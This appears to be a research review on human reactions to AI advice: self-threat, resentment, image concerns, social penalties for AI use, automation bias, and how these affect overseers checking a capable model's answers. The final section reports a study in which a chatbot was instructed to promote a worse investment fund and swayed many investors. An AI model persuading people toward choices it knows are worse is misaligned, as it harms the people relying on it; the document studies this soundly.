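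In an experiment from Asbach's (2024) dissertation, *Do I want to work with this AI?*, people were less willing to work with an AI that had beaten them than with one that had done about as well as they had. They also had less trust in the winning AI's benevolence, integrity and competence. The lower trust in its competence is the most striking result, because the AI had just beaten them. Participants seem to have belittled the AI, which is the opposite of the genius effect, where people exaggerate the ability of someone who outperforms them.

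*Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article that one of the researchers wrote for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, attributes the result to envy, self-doubt or threatened self-esteem. It bases this on earlier research into comparisons between people. But poker rewards bluffing, so a machine that excels at it may seem less honest and well-meaning even to someone who does not feel threatened. Participants might also have assumed that an AI good at poker was too specialised for other work. Repeating the study with a game that involves no deception would help separate these explanations.

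The experiment also did not vary how much participants cared about poker. Tesser's model predicts that losing would bother keen players more than people who never play. If both groups lost the same amount of trust in the AI, threatened self-esteem would be a less convincing explanation for that loss.

Participants still preferred working with an AI to working with a human, whether their opponent had matched or beaten them. Participants in Logg and colleagues' research similarly preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a stranger. An overseer could likewise resent a model for outperforming her but still prefer its help to a colleague's.

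Asbach suggests two conditions under which an AI's superior performance might not put people off. An AI that won by a wide margin would leave less doubt about its ability, and people paid for their results might care more about using a good tool than about having lost to it. Both conditions apply to an overseer who earns more for accurate judgments of a much stronger model. The poker experiment tested neither prediction. Payment alone does not eliminate under-reliance, since many participants in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues chose to rely on their own forecasts even with money at stake.

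Another experiment in the dissertation gives little sign that AI makes competition more personal. Asbach collected data from 613 people who faced a human rival in an auction scenario. The rival had no help, help from another person, or help from one of two AI systems, one more humanlike than the other. Participants rated how likely they were to bid past a preset limit, which would indicate that they wanted to win rather than to make a good purchase.

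Bidders were more inclined to overbid against a rival without help than against one with help, regardless of whether the help came from a person or an AI. This fits the idea that people mind losing less when their opponent has an advantage. The dissertation also cites earlier studies in which people bid less against computers than against humans, as one would expect if losing to a machine mattered less to them.

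### How much of the resistance threat explains

AI can also threaten people by implying that they need help. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time US workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor for help, and others imagined one of them unexpectedly offering it. Participants rated five statements measuring self-threat, such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and four measuring their willingness to accept the help.

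A second experiment, with 571 workers, used a fictional AI assistant built into PowerPoint. Depending on the condition, the assistant helped when asked, offered unrequested help and waited for permission, or attached a draft presentation without asking. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| Scenario | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague helps on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
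| Colleague offers help unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT helps on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT offers help unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant helps on request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant offers help unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant acts unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

In the first experiment, self-threat averaged 2.76 for unrequested help and 2.10 for requested help across the two helpers. The colleague accounts for most of this difference. An unrequested offer raised self-threat by a full point (about 0.8 standard deviations) when it came from the colleague, but by only 0.33 points (about 0.24 standard deviations) when it came from ChatGPT.

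Participants who had asked for help felt more threatened by ChatGPT than by the colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that norms of returning favours make it easier to accept help from a person. When participants had not asked for help, ChatGPT and the colleague were about equally threatening. In the second experiment, an AI assistant that waited for permission was not significantly less threatening than one that acted on its own.

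To estimate how much of the lower willingness came from threat, Harari and Amir used mediation analysis, which multiplies two quantities:

effect through threat = (increase in threat caused by the scenario) × (change in willingness for each extra point of threat)

In the first experiment, each extra point of threat was associated with a drop of 0.42 in willingness. ChatGPT's unrequested offer raised threat by 0.33, so threat would explain about 0.14 of the total 0.52 drop in willingness, or roughly a quarter. The same calculation gives 43% for the PowerPoint assistant when it offered help and 58% when it acted unasked. These shares are approximate because they combine average ratings with a slope estimated across all the scenarios.

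Even these shares may be too high. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random but did not separately assign how threatened people felt. A participant who found the pop-up irritating might have agreed with every unfavourable statement about the helper, including the ones about threat. Harari and Amir acknowledge that a loss of control or autonomy may also have affected people, which they did not try to rule out.

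Their results also show that people resist AI for reasons other than threat. Participants found unrequested help from ChatGPT no more threatening than the same help from the colleague, but they were less willing to accept it (4.91 against 5.46). Doubts about ChatGPT's usefulness could explain the difference, since they also expected its help to improve their performance less.

The scenarios did not say that the AI was better at the task than the participant, but greater ability may make unrequested help more threatening. Harari and Amir cite work by Diebel and colleagues (2024) in which unprompted AI support lowered people's self-esteem about their competence, especially when the AI showed extensive knowledge. Overseers usually expect to see an AI's answers because their job is to judge them, so a closer parallel to the experiment would be a tool that criticised a chemist's verdict before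 she asked for a second opinion.

### When people think AI is inferior

People may resent AI because they look down on it. Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira studied how professional advisers react when clients consult AI. In one scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined working for a travel agency and spending an hour helping a client plan a trip. The client then booked it through either another human agent or an AI agent. A few months later, the client returned to book a new trip.

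Participants were less willing to spend time with the client if the earlier booking had gone to an AI. They had lost the booking in both versions, so the lost business alone cannot explain the difference. In Spassova and Palmeira's explanation, advisers consider AI substantially inferior and feel insulted when a client treats it as comparable to them. The effect persisted even when the client had used AI only for background or complementary information.

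This reaction differs from the one in Tesser's model, because the AI had not outperformed anyone. Spassova speculates that advisers' resentment will not lessen as AI improves, because a better AI could threaten their sense of worth, which would replace the current cause of resentment with a new one. PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* notes that the research relied heavily on role-playing and that reactions might differ in long-standing relationships.

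The scenario measured willingness to work with a client, which may have little to do with how people judge AI advice. A chemist might resent a manager who checks her conclusions against a model's and still judge the model's next answer fairly.

A low opinion of AI can also make people feel better about themselves. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people identical work, telling some that generative AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. Each person then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could do better. The last column of the table gives the difference in standard deviations.

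| Work shown | Confidence, "AI" | Confidence, "human" | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Cartoon caption, good or poor | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Story, repeated | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 | none detected |

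People who thought AI had written a Robert Frost poem were more confident that they could write a better one. In the first story experiment, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written the story were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. People also rated their own captions as funnier after seeing a caption they attributed to AI, but three judges who did not know which group had written which captions found no difference.

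Reich and Teeny explain the results by social comparison. People assume that AI is less creative than humans, so comparing themselves with it is flattering. When the work was a factual paragraph, participants considered AI and human writers about equally able, and the boost to their confidence disappeared. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the mediation analyses, because the researchers randomly assigned people to read either a story or a factual paragraph.

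Defensiveness might also explain these ratings, since claiming to be more creative than a machine is one way to protect self-esteem. If people belittled AI wherever it was a strong rival, they should have belittled its factual writing too, and they did not. But creativity may matter more to their self-image, so the experiment does not rule out defensiveness about creative work.

The experiments do not show that people stay confident when an AI's work is much better than their own. In the experiment with good and poor captions, people who saw the good caption were far less confident than those who saw the poor one (2.71 against 4.11), whether they thought AI or a person had written it. In two further experiments with 800 people each, describing the AI as emotionally deep or authentic also reduced people's confidence. If people come to regard AI as more creative than humans, comparing themselves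 with it could discourage them. None of the main experiments tested a task on which participants considered AI better than a human peer, which is the situation overseers are usually in when they check a more capable model.

Feeling superior to a model could also cause under-reliance. A chemist who thinks a model has no real understanding of chemistry may reject its answers for this reason. A chemist who feels threatened might reject the same answers, so counting rejections would not reveal the cause. Asking both chemists how confident they are before and after seeing the model's work might help, because seeing it should raise the first chemist's confidence and lower the second's. The test would be imperfect, since threatened people may claim more confidence than they feel.

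### Defending human creativity

Creative work may provoke a stronger reaction because many people regard creativity as distinctively human. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 participants and found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The researchers interpret it as a defence against a threat to human distinctiveness.

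That pattern could arise without a feeling of threat. Someone who thinks machines cannot be creative has reason to expect less from a machine's painting, and that expectation could affect what they see in it. Millet and colleagues did not randomly assign people's beliefs about creativity, so people with those beliefs may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about AI.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at threat more directly in *Will people embrace AI art?* All the paintings they used were AI-generated, including those labelled as human work. In their first experiment, 60 students rated 80 paintings, half labelled as AI work and half as human work. They rated the paintings labelled as AI work lower for creativity, beauty, refinement and liking, by a reported 0.63 to 0.92 standard deviations. Each painting always had the same label, so the two sets could have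 differed in quality. However, a separate group who saw the paintings without labels rated the sets about equally, which makes that explanation unlikely.

In a later experiment with 120 participants, Zhang and colleagues found that the bias was stronger when people perceived AI as an existential threat. They also found several influences that need not involve threat. People with favourable attitudes towards AI were less biased. People gave paintings higher ratings when they thought more effort had gone into them. The researchers studied this by describing a fictional AI that took 30 to 40 minutes to produce each painting. People also paid less attention to the emotional side of paintings labelled as AI work, and this was associated with greater bias.

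The bias against AI art shrank when 102 participants used objective scientific criteria instead of artistic ones. Under Antoniou's model, this suggests that doubts about AI's ability, rather than dislike, explain much of the bias. But the change may also have made the task less threatening, because people probably see scientific merit as less central than artistic creativity to what makes humans special.

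Either explanation gives some reason to expect less bias when an overseer checks a calculation than when she rates an essay, although the effects of labels on written work and research need separate evidence. A chemist who cares little whether humans are uniquely creative may still care a great deal about being good at chemistry, and that pride could bias her. Zhang and colleagues excluded art students, so their results do not show how people react when the AI's work is in their own field.

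### Connecting threat to decisions

Participants in the poker, presentation and travel-agency scenarios reported feelings and intentions about imagined events. A real loss may hurt more, but a short scenario can also exaggerate a reaction by drawing attention to one detail. In real work, the same person would also have deadlines and a record of how often the AI had been right. People who say they would rather not work with an AI may still follow its advice when mistakes cost them money.

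Researchers can instead have people collaborate with a real AI. Kozminski University's *When working closely with AI backfires* describes an experiment in which 221 employees from Germany and the Netherlands developed a business idea with an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent either offered ideas unprompted and presented itself as an equal participant, or responded only when addressed. A study of oversight could use the same two kinds of agent but ask participants to accept or reject answers and pay them for each correct decision.

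Self-affirmation might both reduce threat and provide a better test of it. Self-affirmation theory holds that people react defensively when something undermines their view of themselves as good and capable. In a typical exercise, people write about a value that matters to them, such as friendship, which is meant to make a failure elsewhere less threatening. Harari and Amir use the theory to explain why unrequested help hurts, but they did not test such an exercise, and neither did Asbach and colleagues or Reich and Teeny.

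Unrequested AI help was no less threatening when the AI waited for permission. HIIG recommends that companies present AI as a partner that complements people's skills, but this may not be enough either, since Spassova and Palmeira's participants took offence even when the client had used AI as a complementary source. Harari and Amir also propose letting people choose how much initiative an AI takes, postpone its suggestions and easily undo its changes, but have not tested these ideas.

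An affirmation exercise could reduce threat without changing what people know about the AI's accuracy. Researchers could randomly assign some chemists to write about an important value and others to write about something pleasant but unimportant, which would rule out better mood as an explanation. Both groups would then judge the same answers from the same model. If threat makes chemists reject too many answers, the affirmation group should reject fewer correct ones, though it might also accept more wrong ones.

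## Why people follow AI less when others are watching

People may also turn down good AI advice because they worry that accepting it would make them look bad to others. Almog gives the example of a radiologist who rarely departs from an AI's diagnosis. She may be right to agree with it, but her supervisors may take her agreement as a sign of little effort, skill or judgment. Because this worry depends on other people seeing the decision, an experimenter can test for it by changing who sees people's decisions.

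### The field experiment

Almog's field experiment involved 450 US freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork, all with experience of similar tasks. Each earned $10 for a 30-minute job in July 2025, and a score from a human resources specialist helped decide who got a better-paid second job. Workers knew that a fixed 30% of them would get the second job, so they had less reason to fear that relying on the AI would leave less work for people.

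In each of 50 rounds, a worker saw a blurred image and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or oven. The AI then gave its answer. If the two disagreed, the worker could only keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people find hard but miss some that look easy. No worker alone was more accurate than the AI.

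For two thirds of the workers, the HR specialist saw how often they had switched, and for the rest, only their final accuracy. Workers knew what the specialist would see and that expected accuracy was the only criterion, so they had little reason to give up accuracy to switch less. Yet workers whose switching was visible did switch less, and gave up accuracy by doing so.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
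|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time spent on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |

The falls in switching and final accuracy are statistically clear. The extra two seconds are weaker evidence of greater effort, and they did not make first answers detectably more accurate. The effect was steady across the 50 rounds and similar for workers of different sex, ethnicity, education and platform experience.

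Watched workers switched to the AI's answer less often, but they were no better at choosing when to switch. They were right as often as unwatched workers when they followed the AI, but less often when they kept their own answers, because they kept more wrong ones. In the unwatched workers' data, Almog also randomly reversed 14% of the decisions to follow the AI. This reduced their average gain from the AI's help from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the watched workers' 20.3. In terms of signal detection theory, being watched lowered workers' threshold for overriding the AI without improving their sensitivity.

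A worker who copied the AI every time would have answered 85% of the questions correctly. Only 18.5% of the watched workers did better than that, compared with 24.7% of the unwatched workers. Beating 85% means a worker added something to the AI's judgment.

### What the workers feared

After the task, workers chose one of three sentences for the public feedback on their Upwork profile, where future employers could read it. One praised their effort, one their skill and one their confidence in their own judgment. Almog told the watched workers that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and that the sentence they chose could help offset a bad impression.

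| Trait chosen | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Effort remained the most popular choice, but the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Workers seem to have worried that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. If they had mainly feared looking lazy or incompetent, more of them should have chosen effort or skill. The instructions may have exaggerated the shift, since they warned workers who were being watched that heavy use of AI might concern employers, though the warning did not mention confidence. When 283 workers later rated how important it was to show each trait, they rated confidence lowest for work in general but highest for work with AI.

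Half of the watched workers learned that the HR specialist knew about their careful screening and good record on Upwork, but this did not reduce the effect of being watched. Switching fell by 4.6 points in this group and by 4.0 points among the other watched workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers who received the message spent longer on that page of the instructions, so they had probably read it. Many later said the message raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

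The message was about the workers' general quality and did not address how the specialist would view a high switching rate. An evaluator can believe that someone is good at a job and still think less of her for relying on AI. A message that presented well-chosen switches as a sign of good judgment might work better, but the experiment did not include one.

Almog then had 93 of the rehired workers act as evaluators. Each scored 20 real profiles that showed a worker's accuracy and rate of switching in the first job. They had a financial reason to score carefully, because each would be paired with one of these workers, more likely one they had ranked highly, and would earn $0.25 for each answer that worker got right in the second job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches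 therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. All 93 evaluators had themselves worked under observation, but they still penalised others for using the AI.

The penalty may have been partly reasonable. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched to the AI's answer less often probably had more correct first answers and may be more skilled. But that worker may also have passed up good advice, and would do so again. The evaluators were wrong only if heavier users of the AI later did at least as well as other workers with the same accuracy record.

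### A model of the image cost

Almog describes the worker's choice with a simple rule. Switching brings an expected gain in accuracy, but it also has an image cost, which the model expresses in the same units. A worker follows the AI when:

chance that the AI is right − confidence in own answer ≥ image cost

The image cost is how much an evaluator lowers a profile's score for one more point of switching, divided by how much the evaluator raises it for one more point of accuracy. If workers expected the HR specialist to score profiles as the 93 worker-evaluators did, the image cost would be 0.36/1.00, or 36 percentage points of accuracy.

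Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a picture shows a dog, but the answer from an AI that is right 85% of the time is a bear. Her expected gain from switching to the AI's answer is 25 points. If no one can see her switch, there is no harm to her image, so she follows the AI. If the specialist can see it, the harm to her image is equivalent to 36 points and outweighs the gain, so she keeps her answer. If she were only 40% sure, the gain would be 45 points and she would switch even while watched. Being watched lowers the confidence at which she stops following the AI from 85% to 49%, and it changes her decision only when her confidence is between the two.

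The probabilities in this example add up to more than 100%, although the image cannot show both a dog and a bear. In the model, workers compare the two figures directly and revise neither when the answers conflict. If the AI's and the worker's errors are each spread evenly over the other categories, the AI's answer has about a 70% chance of being right and the worker's has about 19%. Keeping her answer would reduce her accuracy more than the model implies.

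The model also predicts that watched workers will give up the least valuable switches first, because those are where they are most confident in their own answers. The results do not fit this well, since the switches they gave up were about as valuable as the average one. Unwatched workers gained about 0.78 correct answers per switch (23.8/30.5), while watched workers lost about 0.81 for each switch they gave up (3.5/4.3). Their confidence may have been a poor guide to which answers to keep, a problem Caplin and colleagues also found among people with low ability.

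Following the AI can improve a person's image. If observers dislike people who overrule the AI, a worker may follow it even when she has better reason to trust herself. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites evidence from Albright (2024) that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges from blame for visible mistakes. If a defendant reoffends after release, the judge can share the blame with the algorithm only if she followed its advice. In the model, both harm and benefit to a person's image reduce accuracy because they move the decision away from the most accurate point.

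### Being seen without consequences

The Upwork workers had a practical reason to care about the evaluator's opinion, since it affected their chance of better-paid work. Almog's companion experiment removed that reason. In it, 220 people did the same kind of image task and won a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

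Participants who expected the review switched on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% in the other group, and their accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. The 2.7-point loss matches the one in the field experiment, but the two samples differ too much to show that career concerns add nothing. Almog calculates that the answers people kept instead of switching were right only about 25% of the time. More of those expecting the review felt uncomfortable about the call (42 of 110, against 27 of 110), and fewer strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 against 55), so some of them apparently knew they were holding back.

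In the companion experiment, the effect came from participants who were not white, and white participants showed no response. The larger field experiment found no such difference between ethnic groups. The subgroups were small and the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Neither experiment separates the effect of being watched from the effect of mentioning switching. Telling people that someone will see their switching also draws their attention to it, and may suggest to them that switching is undesirable. Researchers could tell another group that a computer would record their switches but no person would see them. If that group switched as often as people who were told nothing about recording, the effect would clearly depend on an audience.

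### How observers judge people who use AI

The workers' fears seem justified. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that those who use AI at work both expect and receive lower ratings of their competence and motivation. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of these experiments, in which participants thought less of employees who had help from AI than of those who had help from a colleague or no help at all, so the penalty is not just a dislike of people who need help.

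The penalty also affected a decision with money at stake. Dolan describes a hiring task in which 1,718 people chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, and earned more if their choice performed well. Participants who did not use AI tended to choose non-users, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it. In another experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI.

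However, familiarity with AI may not remove distrust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann conducted with more than 5,000 people. Trust fell whenever someone disclosed using AI, even among people who often used it themselves. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent the loss, and trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) trace the loss to a belief that using AI departs from normal practice and shows less commitment and authenticity.

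Observers might distrust AI users because they expect worse work from them, but AI users can also be rated lower when the work is the same. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical computer code. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. Part of that lower rating is a fair inference, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill when the engineer had help writing it.

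Professionals who judge their peers appear to be harsher. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system, to read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 3.79 when the physician used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, and 4.99 when the physician used it only to verify a decision. Presenting AI as a check removed a little over half of the penalty. The clinicians marked the physician down for using generative AI even though they considered such tools useful for making accurate assessments.

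Patients may care less than clinicians do about whether a physician uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults gave physicians who used AI average competence ratings of 3.58 to 3.71, depending on the use, compared with 3.85 for a physician whose description did not mention AI. An overseer's reputation depends more on colleagues and managers, so the reactions of the Johns Hopkins clinicians are probably the better guide. But those clinicians were volunteers from one hospital system who read a short description of a stranger, whereas colleagues who had worked with the physician for years would have known much more about them.

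### Automatic checks

How the AI becomes involved also matters. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine themselves as the patient in a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. At two points, the technician consulted a reference book, the technician asked an AI to check the image, or an AI monitoring the whole procedure checked it. The AI was always right, and the scan always succeeded.

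On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 when the AI check was automatic, 4.99 when the technician asked for it and 4.61 when the technician consulted the reference book. The rating for automatic checks was statistically higher than the other two, but the difference between asking the AI and consulting the book could be due to chance. A few viewers commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience or uncertainty, while others thought it was conscientious. Some described the automatic check as a safeguard.

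Observers can't judge a technician's confidence from a check that runs every time, which may be why the check did not harm the technician's image. But the experiment did not include a technician working without visible help, so it does not show that automatic AI checks make professionals look better than working alone. Kim and colleagues also found no such advantage when they compared the results with an earlier study of academic advisers. A check that protects someone's image may still feel threatening in private, since Harari and Amir's participants felt more threatened by help they had not requested.

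### Logging an overseer's override rate

A company that pays people to check an AI model's answers can easily record how often each of them overrules it, and managers might treat that rate as a measure of diligence. If a chemist doing this work believes that a low rate makes her look unnecessary or unsure of herself, she has a reason to reject some answers she would otherwise accept, whereas if she thinks a high rate makes her look slow or obstructive, she has a reason to accept answers she doubts. Almog's results support the first prediction more directly, but in the theoretical model, whether she overrules the AI more or less often depends on what she thinks her managers want.

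Setting a target for the override rate could make matters worse. A chemist who has accepted 30 answers in a row might reject the next one just to look attentive. Showing her accuracy next to her override rate might not solve the problem either, because the HR specialist saw both figures and the workers still followed the AI less.

A better measure would use answers the company already knows to be right or wrong. The company could mix these into the chemist's normal work and report the share of each kind that she rejects, so that rejecting more answers indiscriminately would not improve her record. She would still have an audience, however, and the experiments did not test whether people judged this way would still worry about appearing to depend on the AI.

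Keeping no records would remove the audience but would also hide anyone who approves everything. A company could restrict the records to auditors who have no influence on pay, but the companion experiment suggests that even a stranger's brief review can change behaviour. Reporting the rate only for a whole team would let managers notice if the team began accepting or rejecting too much, without exposing any one person's decisions. Running a second AI check on every verdict might also spare chemists from seeming to lack confidence when they ask for one.

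The size of the effect among overseers is uncertain. The Upwork workers were doing a short, low-status job for a client they might never meet again. As Almog notes, few people regard sorting images as a test of intelligence, so a chemist may feel more exposed when she defers to a model about chemistry. But an expert with a secure reputation may feel freer to agree with the model, and someone who knows that a mistake could injure people may worry less about how she looks. The penalty could also fade. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard at work, using it will reveal less about a person.

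In the image task, wrongly accepting an answer counted the same as wrongly rejecting one. Where accepting a wrong answer is much worse, as it often is in safety work, a company may want its overseers to reject more. Watching them would be a poor way to do this, because the Upwork workers' extra rejections were hardly better than random. Telling overseers which errors do the most harm would at least give them a reason to be more skeptical of the answers where it matters.

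## When people trust AI too much

Making overseers more willing to reject an AI's answers helps only if they currently accept too many, which people sometimes do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice; for example, a chemist approves a model's wrong answer. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag; for example, the model's safety review omits a toxic by-product and the chemist does not check for one.

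Automation bias probably develops in steps. The model's answer arrives before the chemist has worked out her own, so she has something to write down and stops searching sooner than she would alone. Because she is no longer considering alternatives, she pays less attention to a measurement that does not fit. She finds no objection and becomes more confident. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which explained automation bias by how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. The newer experiments mostly record answers and confidence, so they support the first and last steps better than those in between.

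### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. About a third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

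Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happened. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same obvious answer as the chatbot, so some participants may have already reached that answer themselves. The 14-point fall in accuracy is better evidence, because the puzzles the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random.

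In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how they treated the chatbot's answers. The values in the last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the rejection rates.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Readiness to reject (*c*) |
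|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Pay and feedback made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, whereas being watched made the workers in Almog's study reject more of both. The experiment on pay and feedback cannot separate their effects, and even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

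### Giving up "I don't know"

An overseer who cannot tell whether an answer is right can say so and pass the case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

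| Experiment | Participants | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 812 in both groups | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 843 in both groups | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
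| 4, unpaid | 853 in both groups | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, and "don't know" answers were just as rare. In the second experiment, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Paid participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, people without AI answered 33% of questions correctly and 46% incorrectly, losing about 1.3 cents per question on average. People with AI answered 17% correctly and 81% incorrectly, losing about 6.4 cents per question.

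Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (in the second experiment, 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 without payment) and gave more correct answers. Payment increased "don't know" answers slightly or not at all, while AI advice greatly reduced them whether or not people were paid. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on these answers, but they found no sign of this.

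Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who expects an AI to know about films has a reason to give its answer instead of "don't know", and more advanced models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Stronger evidence is that people with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right. The same advice misled people less when mistakes cost money, which suggests that some unpaid participants could have resisted it.

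These participants were answering questions, whereas an overseer judges answers, so her equivalent mistake would be to approve an answer she cannot check instead of marking it as unverified. Adding a "cannot tell" button might not prevent this, since Marcoccia and colleagues' participants always had that option and rarely used it when they had AI advice.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse choice

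An AI can also argue for a choice that it could recognise as wrong. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants decide how much to invest in each of six periods and then choose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Someone investing 100 units per period would keep 89.2 units' worth of each purchase with the first fund (98 × 0.91) and 91.2 with the second (94 × 0.97), whatever the market did. For investments of 66 units or less, the first fund was better. Each participant therefore had one right answer, though it was not obvious.

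Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others talked to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, that was told to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Without that instruction, the same model picked the better fund 99% of the time when asked.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other |
|---|---|---|
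| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot increased the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and reduced it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It made investors much more likely to agree with it but hardly changed their ability to tell good advice from bad. Their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of that ability, was 0.73. It would have been 0.70 if they had ignored the advice and chosen as the unadvised group did.

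Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, might earn a bonus from their choice. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because they did not know which fund would earn the bonus and so could not tell which way the advice might be biased. People were persuasive too, and the small group of professionals was nearly as persuasive as the chatbot, so the results do not show that people are swayed only by machines.

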